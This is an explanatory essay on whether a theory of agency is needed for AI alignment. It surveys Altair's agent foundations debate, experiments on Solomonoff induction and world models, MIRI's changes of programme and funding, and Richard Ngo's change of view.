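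The difference in vocabulary may itself cause problems. *Antibiotic resistance in the wild* asks physicians, microbiologists and evolutionary biologists to agree on their terms so that they can work together on resistance. Agreeing on terms is a modest kind of deconfusion that requires no new theory.

### What the comparison can settle

People who ask whether biologists need evolutionary theory may be asking whether it is useful to biology, whether each biologist needs it, or whether biologists needed it before they could do anything else. The theory is useful to biology, as refuges for insects show. But many biologists and doctors seldom use it, and nobody needed it to start breeding sheep, vaccinating people or treating infections.

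If agency is similar, Wei Dai's claim of incidental utility holds up, and so does Shah's decision to work on something else. The comparison gives less support to the claim that a theory of agency has to come first. In medicine, progress usually came from trial and error, and theory later helped people understand and improve what they were doing. This worked because most failures harmed a limited number of patients and the survivors could learn from them. Anyone who accepts Yudkowsky's argument about the first critical try will say that AGI is more like the cotton crop, where regulators had to act before the pests adapted, and the history of medicine doesn't disprove that view.

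A person who doesn't need a theory may still depend on others who have one. A cotton farmer can plant a refuge because the rules require it, without having heard of recessive genes. Soares hopes for a similar division of labour in deconfusion. But someone has to turn the theory into instructions that a farmer or an engineer can follow.

Issa Rice's wiki page *Something like realism about rationality* suggests that Shah's case may also need the premise that even an exact theory of agents is hard to apply to an AI system built without it. Biology is evidence against this as a general rule, since the Price equation describes bacteria even though nobody used it to design them. But biologists can count bacteria, while nobody can yet measure a neural network's goals in a comparable way.

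Before Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, he had spent five years collecting specimens around the world, studied barnacles for eight years and corresponded with breeders for much of his life, which is awkward for people who want to begin with theory. He said that he had gathered his facts without any theory, but Ayala argues in *Darwin and the scientific method* that this account was meant for the public and contradicts how Darwin really worked. Darwin also wrote that "all observation must be for or against some view" to be of any use. He had views to test from early on, but also an enormous stock of plants, animals and fossils to test them against. Even the biologists in Demski's comparison, who ought to want to invent evolution, have already seen how similar the animals are.

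## Can a theory of agency be developed without experiments?

In his August 2025 essay *Agent foundations*, Alex Altair writes that people who study agency have enough data but lack understanding. He accepts that nobody could have worked out chemistry by thinking alone, because everyday observations fit too many theories of matter. But he has lived among agents for decades, and he believes that what he and his colleagues already know contains the answers to their questions, much as axioms settle whether a conjecture is true.

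So he spends his time reading mathematics books, pacing around and trying to prove theorems. When people ask what experiments he plans, he feels as if they were asking why he hasn't soldered a prototype. Powerful agents don't exist yet, and he thinks they would be too dangerous to build for an experiment. He also thinks existing AI models don't display the phenomenon he is trying to understand.

Altair's main precedent is the theory of computation. Engineers can build a computer from gears or from transistors, and the same theorems apply to both. Once mathematicians had a good definition of computation, they could answer important questions about it without checking any machine. Altair doubts that Archimedes could have developed this theory, because nothing in his experience would have suggested the right concepts. But he thinks people in the time of Charles Babbage, who designed mechanical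 computers in the 19th century, could have done so if they had needed to.

Altair also mentions cosmologists, who can't intervene in the early universe, and nuclear physicists, whose first reactions and detonations mostly went as planned. These are weaker examples, because both groups had a lot of measurements. Before Enrico Fermi's team started the first reactor in 1942, they built smaller piles of uranium and graphite and measured the neutrons in them. In 1954, American physicists tested a hydrogen bomb that they expected to release about 6 megatons. It released 15 because, although their theory was good, they had wrongly assumed that one of the two kinds of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing.

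### Why critics want data

An anonymous commenter replied to the essay that for every simplified model that captures how something works, there are a great many similar-looking ones that don't, and that researchers can tell them apart only by testing them against data. The commenter argued that people overestimate how often elegant mathematics describes the world because they hear about the successes and not the failures.

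In the early 1600s, for example, the astronomer Johannes Kepler worked out a model of Mars's motion that used a circular orbit. It agreed with Tycho Brahe's observations to within about 8 minutes of arc, roughly a quarter of the Moon's apparent width. Kepler rejected it because he knew that Brahe's measurements were more accurate than that, and he eventually found that the orbit is an ellipse. He couldn't have learned this by thinking about elegance, because a circle is at least as elegant as an ellipse.

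Even a few tests can help enormously. Suppose that one model in a million is right, and that a wrong model has a 1% chance of passing any given test. After three independent tests, the expected number of wrong models left is about

$$10^{6} \times 0.01^{3} = 1$$

Theorists can also rule out models by reasoning alone. Demski and Garrabrant needed no experiment to show that the agent in the five-and-ten problem chooses badly. But arguments like theirs only rule out models that lead to contradictions or absurd choices, so a coherent model could survive them and still have nothing to do with the AI systems people build.

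The commenter also disagreed that there is nothing to experiment on. Researchers can observe humans and cheaply run experiments on AI models that are somewhat intelligent and somewhat agent-like. The commenter saw no reason to expect that a theory of agency that applies to neither would apply to the first AGI. The commenter also thought that at least one important question requires data, namely which aspects of human and AI thinking the agent model describes well and which it describes badly.

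### Thought experiments

Another commenter, aysja, replied that many foundational ideas came from philosophical or mathematical thinking. Her examples include Einstein's thought experiments about simultaneity, information theory, and Erwin Schrödinger's prediction that the hereditary material would be an "aperiodic crystal". A crystal that repeats one pattern can store very little information, but a chain of ten units, each one of four kinds, has 4<sup>10</sup> possible arrangements, or about a million. Schrödinger published this idea in 1944, nine years before James Watson and Francis Crick described the structure of DNA. But he also drew on experiments in which biologists had caused mutations with X-rays.

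aysja added that most experiments come to nothing too, and that a low success rate can be acceptable if the successes are valuable enough. The anonymous commenter answered that scientists are supposed to discard ideas that fail, and that the theories on her list succeeded only because people later tested and corrected them.

The two sides disagree less than the tone of the exchange suggests. aysja was describing where ideas come from, while the anonymous commenter was describing how people find out which are right. Altair agreed that ideas have to be checked, and explained that by "experiments" he hadn't meant "any contact with reality". He constantly worries about whether his assumptions match the world, and once he has a theory that makes strong claims, he intends to work out concrete ways to apply it. "But I don't even have one yet," he wrote, "so there's not really anything to check."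 He had been working on it for more than three years and wouldn't be surprised if it took a few more.

Not testing a theory that doesn't exist yet is reasonable, but without tests, other people can't tell early on whether the theory will succeed, and Altair may not be able to either.

### What Turing was doing

Altair wrote that Alan Turing developed computability theory to understand computation "so that we could actually build better computers". One commenter, gjm, doubted this, and another, dsj, recalled from Andrew Hodges's biography that Turing had been trying to solve a problem in pure mathematics. Altair said he hadn't been very confident of his version. The title of Turing's 1936 paper, "On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem", supports dsj's account. Nobody had yet built an electronic general-purpose computer, and the "computer" in the paper is a person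 calculating with pencil and paper.

The *Entscheidungsproblem*, or decision problem, which David Hilbert had posed, asks for a mechanical method that can tell whether any given statement of logic follows from the rules of logic alone. To show that no such method exists, Turing first had to define "mechanical method". He did so with an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a finite list of rules. In its modern form, his argument goes roughly like this:

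1. Suppose some program *H* can tell whether any program, given any input, eventually stops.
2. Then someone can write a program *D* that takes the text of a program, uses *H* to find out whether that program stops when given its own text, and does the opposite.
3. If *D* receives its own text, it stops if and only if it doesn't stop. This is impossible, so *H* can't exist.
4. Turing showed how to translate claims about what a machine will do into statements of logic. A method for deciding every such statement would therefore give us *H*, so that method can't exist either.

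The correction supports Altair's argument in one way, since Turing arrived at an extremely useful definition through even purer thought than Altair had supposed. But Turing knew what his definition had to achieve, because Hilbert had asked a definite question. Nobody has posed a comparable question about agency that everyone would recognise as the right one.

Turing could also check his definition without an experiment. Alonzo Church had independently defined computation using functions instead of machines, and Turing proved that the two definitions cover exactly the same calculations. When people reach the same concept from different intuitions, that is good evidence that they have found something real. Definitions of agency haven't converged so far. For example, Hubinger's definition of an optimiser requires an internal search, and Demski objected that this leaves out anything that works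 like a very powerful plant.

Computation may also be unusually easy to formalise. The anonymous commenter took this point from Conor Leahy, who contrasted computation with consciousness and philosophical method, where it isn't clear that there is one coherent thing to define. Even the theory of computation doesn't establish which results matter in practice. Complexity theorists count an algorithm as efficient if it takes 10<sup>30</sup> × *n* steps on an input of length *n*, though nobody could run it.

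Mateusz Bagiński, who was sympathetic to the essay, thought that agency might turn out to be like computation or like the study of complex systems, where people can prove some neat results but have to observe or simulate the rest. He mentioned Kleiber's law, by which an animal's energy use *B* grows with its mass *M* roughly as

$$B \propto M^{3/4}$$

An animal's energy use rises roughly with its mass to the power of ¾, so an animal 10,000 times as heavy as another uses only about 1,000 times as much energy. Max Kleiber found this pattern in measurements in the 1930s, and in 1997 Geoffrey West and colleagues derived it mathematically from the branching networks that carry resources around the body. They probably would not have looked for a proof that the exponent is ¾ if nobody had measured it.

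### The comparison with string theory

Nate Showell thought agent foundations was more like string theory than early computer science. String theorists study lengths and energies far beyond the reach of any existing accelerator. Showell complained that agent foundations researchers similarly study idealised superintelligent systems, and that they use humans and existing AI mainly as examples to fit their theories to afterwards.

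Altair replied that he wants a general theory of agency that can make testable predictions about current and near-future systems. Showell said he had been describing the field's method, not its goal, and that he would like to see the predictions. Altair answered that most of the field, including Garrabrant, Demski and Wentworth, doesn't work by reasoning about idealised superintelligence.

Altair's reply is hard to reconcile with his claim that existing models don't display the phenomenon he studies. He could say that a good theory would predict how much agency a given system has, and that it would predict little in today's models. But that prediction would be testable, so experiments on today's models would be relevant to his work.

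The comparison may even be too favorable to agent foundations. Another commenter, Mitchell Porter, explained that many versions of string theory contain the particles we know, and that the real test is whether a version gives them the right masses and interaction strengths. These are hard to calculate, but string theorists know which numbers they have to match, while theorists of agency have no such list.

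### Language models and Solomonoff's predictor

Cole Wyeth answered Showell's request for predictions with an experiment on Solomonoff's predictor, the part of AIXI that favours shorter programs when it predicts what comes next. Several papers had claimed that language models approximate this ideal when they learn from the text they are given, without any change to their weights. These included *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) and a paper Wyeth had co-written, but he hadn't seen convincing experimental evidence for the claim.

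A predictor that gives probability *p* to the symbol that actually comes next has a loss of −ln *p*, so someone who guesses blindly between 0 and 1 loses ln 2, or about 0.69, on every digit. If a program of ℓ bits prints some sequence *x*, Solomonoff's predictor gives *x* a probability *M*(*x*) of at least 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>, which limits its total loss:

$$-\ln M(x) \le \ell \ln 2$$

For a 20-bit program that prints 200 digits, the total loss is at most about 14, compared with about 139 for blind guessing.

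In *LLM in-context learning as approximating Solomonoff* (2025), Wyeth describes testing how well GPT-2 models of several sizes could predict 10,000 binary outputs of randomly chosen programs, digit by digit. GPT-2 models are early language models that OpenAI trained on ordinary text. He compared them with a similar network that he had trained on the outputs of random programs, and with simple statistical models that predict each digit from the few before it. The specially trained network did best by a small margin, and all the GPT-2 models easily beat the statistical ones.

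Wyeth designed the experiment as an attempt to refute the theory. If the GPT-2 models had done badly, it would have been hard to maintain that they approximate Solomonoff's predictor. Their success is weaker evidence that they do. Larger models had a slight advantage on long sequences but weren't consistently better. Wyeth had also trained his comparison network for only 52,000 steps, while Google DeepMind had trained a similar one for 500,000, so the small gap between his network and the GPT-2 models may partly reflect its shorter training. He concluded that the models might be approximating Solomonoff's predictor or might be doing something else that happens to work. A commenter suggested that any learner able to express a very wide range of patterns would pass the test, because simple patterns can usually be expressed in more ways and such a learner would tend to find them first.

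Wyeth later wrote that he had predicted the result, although his original post called it surprising. He also cited a study he hadn't yet looked into, which approached the question from the other direction. Bloem (2025), in *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, asked whether a network can learn something useful from the output of random computations before it sees any real data. In Bloem's analogy, a monkey at a typewriter has to hit every letter of Shakespeare by chance, but a monkey at a computer only has to type a program that prints Shakespeare, which could be much shorter.

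Bloem repeatedly fed random characters through small neural networks with random settings, so that the output gradually acquired structure, and trained a larger network to predict it. The theory behind this is simple. Let *m* be a mixture of many sources of data, in which source *c* has weight *w*<sub>c</sub>. Then for any data *x*,

$$m(x) \ge w_c\, p_c(x), \qquad -\log_2 m(x) \le -\log_2 p_c(x) + \log_2 \frac{1}{w_c}$$

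If the real source has a weight of 1/1024, someone who predicts with the mixture loses at most 10 bits in total compared with someone who knew the source from the start. This limit stays the same however much data there is, so the loss matters less as the data grows.

Without any further training, Bloem's network did better than chance on all six simple datasets in his main experiment, and on some it beat a statistical model that learned from the same sequence. Its predictions improved as he made it larger. He also reports that networks trained this way then learn faster from real data and generalise better.

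The inequality holds regardless of the experiment's result. The experiment tested whether random computations have enough in common with useful data for the method to help at a practical scale. A failure would have been disappointing but easy to explain away, since Bloem's theory allows the fixed penalty to grow rapidly with each round of random computation. His study was therefore a less risky test than Wyeth's, but a more useful one, because it led to a method people can apply.

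Both studies concern prediction, which is only part of agency, and some people doubt that Solomonoff's predictor is the right ideal even for prediction. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, describes the predictor as an attempt to meet two plausible requirements about computability. He argues that the attempt fails, and he questions the predictor's value as an ideal for machine learning. His argument is a generalised form of one by the philosopher Hilary Putnam, so this objection came from theory, not from an experiment.

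### Do capable agents need a model of the world?

In 1991, the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed that intelligent machines could react to what they sense without building an internal model of the world. Richens, Abel and colleagues proved in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that agents must have such a model if they are good at a wide enough range of tasks with several steps. Their result also bears on Soares's question of what it means to reason about the world, because they define a world model precisely as an estimate of how likely each action in each situation is to lead to each possible next situation.

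Their proof shows how to extract these probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose a robot can press a button that opens a door with some unknown probability. An investigator tells it to press the button 100 times and lets it choose between two goals, getting at most *k* openings or getting more than *k*. Its first move reveals its choice. A competent robot will choose the more likely goal. If it chooses "more than 29" when *k* is 29 but "at most 30" when *k* is 30, the door opens about 30% of the time. The investigator has learned this without pressing the button or looking inside the robot.

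More generally, suppose an agent can pursue goals with up to *n* steps, and succeeds at each goal at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would. If *P* is the true probability of some transition, the extracted estimate satisfies

$$\left|\hat{P} - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

When *P* is ½ and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.075 for an agent that can handle 101 steps, and about 0.0075 for one that can handle 10,001. Agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action are an exception. Richens and colleagues proved that even an optimal agent of this kind needn't have a world model.

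An experiment can't refute a theorem, but it can show that the theorem doesn't apply. This theorem assumes a finite world with fixed probabilities, in which the agent sees everything and can get from any state to any other. It also assumes that the agent is reasonably good at every goal up to a given length, which real agents are not. So Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random artificial world with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about its world model. The extraction method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank at about the predicted rate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

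The method could easily have failed in this experiment, so its success is informative, though a world with 20 states is very far from the one language models operate in. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the claim to agents that can't see everything. The 2025 theorem shows only that an agent's choices contain the information in a world model, not that the agent uses that model to plan.

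In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem that people often cite as proof that anything able to control a system must be a model of that system. According to Richens and colleagues, it shows only that, under several strong assumptions, a good controller always responds to the same state in the same way. This supports the critics' worry about elegant theorems that don't mean what people think, but finding the mistake took a careful reading of the proof, not an experiment.

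The phrase "world model" still needs clarifying. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people use it for video generators, learned simulators and several other things. In the work by Richens and colleagues, the investigator has to give the agent its goals to extract its world model, so the work leaves out what worries alignment researchers most, which is goals that nobody gave the agent.

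### Measuring goal-directedness

Other researchers have tried to measure how strongly a system pursues a goal. In 2024, Matt MacDermott and colleagues proposed asking how much better one can predict a system's actions by assuming that it is pursuing a particular goal than by guessing at random. If there are four possible actions and the assumption gives the actual one a probability of 97% instead of 25%, the improvement is

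$$\log_2 \frac{0.97}{0.25} \approx 1.96 \text{ bits per action}$$

A thermostat can score well on such a measure even though it does no internal search, so the measure avoids Demski's objection about plants. But it can't distinguish between the two possible goals in the maze with red doors, since both predict the agent's actions in training equally well.

In 2025, Richens's co-author Tom Everitt and other colleagues measured how fully language models use their abilities when given a goal. They tested each model's abilities on separate small tasks, calculated how well it should do on a larger task that combines them, and compared this with how well it did. For example, a model isn't fully pursuing the goal of building a tall tower if it can measure and stack blocks but builds a shorter tower than those abilities allow. Most of the models fell short in this way. The shortfall was relatively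 consistent from task to task, and telling the models to try harder made only a moderate difference.

Everitt's experiment could have counted against a concept as well as a theory. If the scores had varied wildly between tasks, that would have suggested that "goal-directedness" is a loose name for several properties of a model. The scores were consistent, which gives some support to treating it as a single property. But here too the researchers supplied the goal, so the scores don't show whether a model has goals of its own.

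### Is "empirical grounding" a poor compromise?

Despite these examples, few people have applied the theories of MIRI and its allies to current AI. In a comment on *Agent foundations reminds me of continental philosophy* (2026), someone who had given a talk on the field asked why nobody had tried to find out whether ChatGPT uses logical induction, or how Gemini updates its beliefs. The commenter reasoned that if the theories apply to any agent, they should apply to systems that can at least imitate one, and that if they don't, it would be interesting to find out why.

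Another commenter replied that nobody can experiment on superintelligence before it exists, and that it is better to spend decades inventing a way to study what we can't yet observe than to map everything we already can. Someone else answered that current systems are still informative, because the AI we build now will influence which of the many possible kinds of superintelligence we eventually get. The reply was that AI may invent a completely different way of building AI. All of these claims could be partly true, and how much theorists can learn from today's models depends on how different later ones will be.

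*Toward a paradigm for agent foundations*, a 2026 series of posts by Fernand0, calls it meaningless to compromise by saying that agent foundations should continue but needs more empirical grounding. The series argues that if agency is like computation, a finished theory will be a self-contained set of concepts and proofs. Experiments on agents would then fall outside the theory, just as engineers who build computers apply computability theory but don't add to it. If agency isn't like computation, there is no such field to ground, and researchers should drop the name and do empirical work on whatever is left, which might be parts of several subjects that people had confused with one another.

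Fernand0 is right that people can agree on the compromise for incompatible reasons. A supporter and a sceptic may both say that much of the field's work is worthless, the supporter because they think a new field has to try many bad ideas, and the sceptic because they think the field is a mistake.

The argument is about a finished theory, though, and researchers don't have one. Data can help people find a theory even if the theory ends up as pure mathematics. As a teenager in the 1790s, Carl Friedrich Gauss studied tables of prime numbers and noticed that near a large number *x*, about one number in every ln *x* is prime. Near a million, that is about one in 14. Mathematicians proved this in 1896 without mentioning his tables, but they knew what to prove because of the pattern he had found there.

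Fernand0 allows that experiments might identify which parts of agent foundations are worth pursuing, but says this work would take place outside the field. That is a dispute about where to draw the field's boundary. Altair told his anonymous critic that the entire purpose of his research is to apply it in practice, so somebody inside or outside the field will have to find out whether his definitions fit the systems that companies build.

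## What has happened to each side's programme, and who has changed their mind?

MIRI spent about three years trying to combine theories of agency with working software before its leaders gave up. The institute had changed direction before. Yudkowsky co-founded it in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. He later decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and the institute turned to alignment around 2003. From about 2006 to 2012, it mostly tried to build communities of people interested in risks from AI. Agent foundations became its focus only in 2013, a year before it published its agenda.

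### From theorems to software

One problem on the 2014 agenda concerned "tiling agents", which build successors that reason as they do, which build their own successors, like a row of tiles. Suppose an agent will run a successor only if it can prove that the successor will act well. The successor acts on its own proofs, so the agent has to trust them. But by Löb's theorem, a consistent formal system can't prove in general that whatever it proves is true. The agent could give its successor a weaker system that it can vouch for, but then each generation's system would be weaker than the last. Soares wrote in 2018 that he had stumbled across a solution to the original version of this problem, and that a paper would be out soon, "or, at least, eventually".

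By then he was mainly working on something else. In 2017, MIRI had begun a second programme, in which researchers wrote software to test their intuitions. They wanted an alternative to gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts a network's internal numbers *θ* in whatever direction most quickly reduces its error *L*, with a step size *η*:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$$

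Developers can apply ordinary machine learning to almost any task, but nobody designs the resulting machinery, and people often can't understand it. MIRI hoped for a method that would be as widely applicable but transparent from the start. It didn't expect the method to be as fast as ordinary machine learning or to sort pictures of cats any time soon.

Its researchers were optimistic and thought good engineers could speed up the new work, whereas they had previously needed an unusual kind of mathematician. Soares wrote that "none of us expect this research to die soon".

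MIRI also decided to keep most of the new work private. Comments on Bensinger's post *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018) reproduce some of its reasons. Researchers knew that an insight about alignment might also help someone build dangerous AI, so they shied away from ideas whose consequences they hadn't thought through. They reported that they could think more freely at closed retreats. Ben Pace thought the policy was sensible for making research progress but a very bad strategy for building a field. Someone planning a dissertation on related problems worried about unknowingly duplicating MIRI's results. Another commenter argued for several independent teams, because they are less likely to overlook the same fatal flaw. It later became clear that, if the work failed, the policy would also leave outsiders little chance of finding out why.

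### "Largely failed"

By December 2019, MIRI's leaders were disappointed with the concrete results. A year later, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He didn't know whether they had executed it badly, the subject was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. They lost hope partly because they were moving too slowly, given how soon AGI might arrive.

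Lack of money doesn't seem to have been the problem. In 2020, MIRI received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and about $1.1 million from other donors. It spent just over $7.4 million, including the cost of moving staff during the pandemic.

People sometimes take this announcement as MIRI's verdict on agent foundations, but it was about the 2017 programme. The same update picked out two pieces of conceptual work as MIRI's most interesting public research of the year. In one, Garrabrant developed "Cartesian frames", which don't assume a fixed boundary between an agent and its environment. A frame consists of a set *A* of things the agent could do, a set *E* of ways everything else could be, and a rule that gives the resulting world, *a*·*e*. The agent can ensure that the world belongs to some set *S* if

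$$\exists a \in A \;\; \forall e \in E: \;\; a \cdot e \in S$$

A person deciding whether to take an umbrella can ensure that they have one, but not that the weather is dry. Theorists can divide the same possible worlds in many ways, treating a person, a household or part of a brain as the agent. This partly answers Alex Flint's complaint that people mistake one model of agency for agency itself.

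The other piece was infra-Bayesianism, by Kosoy and Alex Appel. Ordinary Bayesian reasoning can go wrong if the truth isn't among the hypotheses a reasoner considers, and an agent smaller than its world can't consider them all. Roughly speaking, Kosoy and Appel's reasoner uses a whole set *C* of probability distributions and picks the action with the best worst case:

$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a} \min_{p \in C} \operatorname{E}_p[U(a)]$$

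For example, suppose a bag contains 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. A bet that pays $1 for red is worth about 33 cents whatever the proportions are. A bet that pays $1 for black could be worth nothing, so the reasoner bets on red, using what it knows without having to guess the proportions.

Asked in 2022 how people at MIRI felt about their research, Rob Bensinger answered that they were discouraged. He wrote that Yudkowsky and Soares "feel that their past alignment research efforts failed" and knew of no new direction promising enough to work on themselves. He later explained that, as he understood it, they thought the research was producing some results, but too slowly to affect whether humanity survives. He cautioned that neither man had checked his wording. Other MIRI researchers were still working on the older problems.

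### From research to policy

At the start of 2024, MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. MIRI now wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. It had become even less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and the public and politicians had taken the danger more seriously in 2023 than it expected. Most of MIRI's researchers answered a poll in autumn 2023 about when AGI would arrive, and their median estimate was nine years. One staff member dissented in a footnote, arguing that research was still MIRI's greater advantage in the longer run.

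The agent foundations team, including Garrabrant and Demski, left MIRI in mid-2024. According to *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024), the leadership had considered changing the team's focus, or hosting it as an independent group with its own funding, before deciding to part ways. One reader asked why an organisation that wants to pause AI wouldn't support the research that the pause is supposed to make time for. Bensinger replied that the leadership didn't have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it, though he thought it was better for the world that the work existed.

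Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that he had been out of a job for a little over a month and hadn't secured any funding. He had set up a Patreon page where members of the public could pay for his work. Several former MIRI researchers were part of a new network called AFFINE, which applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund but received relatively little.

MIRI itself did not shrink much. *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025) puts its expected spending for the year at $7.1 million, close to the 2020 figure. MIRI had about seven full-time communications staff and a team working on how governments could enforce a halt, but did only a little alignment research.

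### What did MIRI's failure show?

Of Soares's three explanations, only a mistake in the theory would count against the ideas themselves, and mainly against those behind the 2017 programme. Poor execution would count only against MIRI, and great difficulty would make it less likely that anyone could finish in time.

How far someone should change their mind depends on what they expected. Suppose a person in 2017 thought there was a 50% chance that MIRI's approach was sound, and that even a sound approach had only a 10% chance of succeeding within three years. If an unsound approach was certain to fail, the chance that the approach is sound after a failure is

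$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 1} \approx 0.47$$

That person has learned very little. Someone who had given a sound approach a 60% chance of succeeding in that time should lower their confidence that the approach is sound from 50% to about 29%. The failure should therefore trouble MIRI's enthusiasts more than people who always regarded the programme as a long shot.

The departure of the agent foundations team is more direct evidence, because the people who lost hope had supported the work for a decade and knew it well. But they were judging whether it would succeed in time, and someone who expects AGI much later could agree with them about the pace and still fund it. They were also at least as pessimistic about most other alignment research. In 2020, MIRI's leaders said that losing confidence in their own programme hadn't made them think better of the alternatives. A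 critic of agent foundations who cites their judgment therefore has to explain why it should count against theory but not against applied work.

In an online discussion of MIRI's change of direction, one person gave the decision some weight because of MIRI's experience and record. Another agreed that MIRI's earlier research probably wouldn't yield many useful results, but was optimistic about other theories of agency and learning, such as natural abstractions (Wentworth's idea that many different minds will come to use the same concepts) and singular learning theory (a mathematical account of how neural networks learn). MIRI's leaders hadn't worked on singular learning theory, so their failure is little evidence against it.

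Some people at MIRI still defend the old programme. In a discussion of the 2025 fundraiser, an employee speaking personally called the agent foundations team a "slam dunk at the time", because it produced a lot of good research and many of its ideas became foundational in discussions of agency. The employee also thought that a large research push, which they dated to 2020 and 2021, was the right bet even though it produced essentially nothing. The employee was judging their own organisation, and the success they describe is influence on how people discuss agency, which falls well short of making an AI system safer.

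### Who does the work now?

No single organisation has taken MIRI's place. Altair works with the research group Dovetail, Wentworth continues to look for robust definitions, and Kosoy has her own programme in learning theory. Researchers met at Carnegie Mellon University in 2025 for a conference on agent foundations. In the discussion of the 2024 newsletter, someone involved with AFFINE complained that the field still had no institutional home and that people would apparently have to apply for grants individually.

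Working outside MIRI may suit the work in some ways. One commenter had drafted an open letter urging MIRI to keep the team, but decided after talking to its members that they would be better off outside an organisation that wasn't hopeful about their work. They could set their own agenda and raise their own money, possibly from people who disliked MIRI's politics. So far, raising money has been the difficult part. Far more people work on applied research, and Arb Research roughly estimated that training teams at AI companies alone had over 500.

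New researchers can also enter the field through MATS, a programme that pairs them with mentors. One mentor, Richard Ngo, writes on his MATS page that existing theories poorly describe agents that model, merge with or threaten one another. He lets his mentees choose their own projects, as long as they aim for a clear conceptual understanding of something interesting. *Hierarchical Agency* similarly calls for a mathematical theory in which an agent made of smaller agents is the same kind of object as its parts.

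### Ngo's reversal

Ngo is the most prominent critic of this research to have changed his mind. In 2025, he wrote that his position had changed "dramatically" over the previous few years. He now basically endorsed something very close to what he had called realism about rationality, but said he would need to reread his 2018 essay to work out exactly how close.

A commenter on *Agent foundations* quotes an exchange that shows how far Ngo has moved. A reader of his 2018 essay had compared realists to early astronomers, who were right to look for a simple law of planetary motion even though their first one was wrong. Ngo replied that the story would go differently for sociologists who wanted to know what makes people happy. He said they could make progress through experiments, while theorists might spend a long time writing elegant equations based on unjustified simplifications. In 2025, he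 wrote that people should treat sociology, ethics and related subjects much more like physics.

The change was gradual. In AXRP's *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (2022), Ngo compared intelligence to size. No single test determines whether one thing is bigger than another, but it still makes sense to say that some machines are bigger than people. He also thought one could hope for a more precise theory of intelligence, and compared this to the history of the concept of energy.

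He has given two reasons for thinking better of agent foundations. He used to see it mostly as the study of reasoners with unlimited computing power, which he still doesn't consider very relevant, but he now also sees it as the study of idealised interactions between many agents. Logical induction, for example, gets its probabilities from a market of competing traders. The second reason is that developing new ideas himself made him appreciate how thoroughly concepts can break down and re-form. He compared this to what people learn when they lose a strong religious faith.

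After leaving OpenAI, Ngo began work on what he calls a scale-free theory of intelligent agency, one that would apply equally to parts of a mind, whole people, companies and countries. He thinks the standard theory fails here because it has no good account of how agents combine. His example is two agents, Alice and Bob, who each want as much cake as possible. Suppose they merge into one agent that maximises a weighted average of their utilities, with weight *w* on Alice's. If there are *N* cakes and Alice gets *c*, then

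$$U = wc + (1-w)(N-c) = (1-w)N + (2w-1)c$$

If *w* is more than ½, the merged agent gives Alice every cake. If *w* is less than ½, it gives them all to Bob. At exactly ½ it doesn't care who gets them, so the slightest incentive could lead it to take everything from either one. They could toss a coin, but an agent that maximises expected utility never prefers a coin toss to both of its outcomes, since the value of the toss lies between them:

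$$\tfrac{1}{2}U(X) + \tfrac{1}{2}U(Y) \le \max\big(U(X),\, U(Y)\big)$$

The loser would also have a strong reason to back out. Ngo concludes that an agent may be better described as a coalition whose members each keep some power. He compares this to democracy, in which people accept some inefficiency because they wouldn't trust a dictator to keep looking after their interests.

Several readers disputed the argument. One pointed out that if Alice cares only about the expected number of cakes, she should be happy with a deal that gives her slightly more than twice as many half the time. And if each extra cake matters less than the last, a weighted average can produce a sensible division, such as an even split when the utilities are √*c* and √(*N* − *c*) and the weights are equal. Ngo agreed that he had been "a bit lazy" and rewrote the passage. He still thinks the standard approach fails once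 agents can't fully trust each other or foresee every situation.

Another reader suggested that two AIs could solve the problem of trust by jointly building a successor whose code both can inspect. Ngo answered that this works only if the goals are explicit in the code, which they aren't in an uninterpretable neural network. A different critic thought a coalition would be unstable, because its members might choose a leader at random and become an ordinary maximiser. Ngo replied that countries that fall into dictatorship tend to be overtaken by those that don't. That is a large historical claim to base a theory of minds on. Ngo acknowledged that the idea needs much more mathematical structure before it can be a meaningful theory of agency.

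Ngo hopes that a theory like this could eventually help people monitor groups of activations inside a neural network for signs of lying, though he admits that some failures would escape such monitoring. He has also said he is excited enough about the theory to work on it even if its applications to safety failed, so safety isn't his only reason for working on it.

Ngo is unhappy with the alternatives too. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, he writes that the alignment community keeps failing to achieve its goals and often adopts strategies that backfire. Elsewhere he has criticised safety researchers for approaching alignment like engineers trying to make something work instead of scientists trying to understand it. His reversal carries some weight because he knew the objections to agent foundations unusually well, having made many of them. But it came from new ideas and from reinterpreting old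 results, and he hasn't reported an experiment that should persuade other sceptics.

### Has anyone moved the other way?

Paul Christiano turned early on from problems like MIRI's to methods for training machine-learning systems. Wei Dai gave up decision theory, but one of his reasons was that it might help people build more capable AI, which does not imply that he thought it useless.

Others changed jobs without clearly changing their minds. Evan Hubinger left MIRI for Anthropic, and Buck Shlegeris left to help found Redwood Research, which does applied safety research. But Hubinger was already working on current machine learning at MIRI. He said his biggest project of 2020 was probably an overview of 11 proposals for aligning systems built with it. Yudkowsky and Soares stopped doing alignment research. They now think people shouldn't attempt technical alignment before finding ways to make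 humans smarter.

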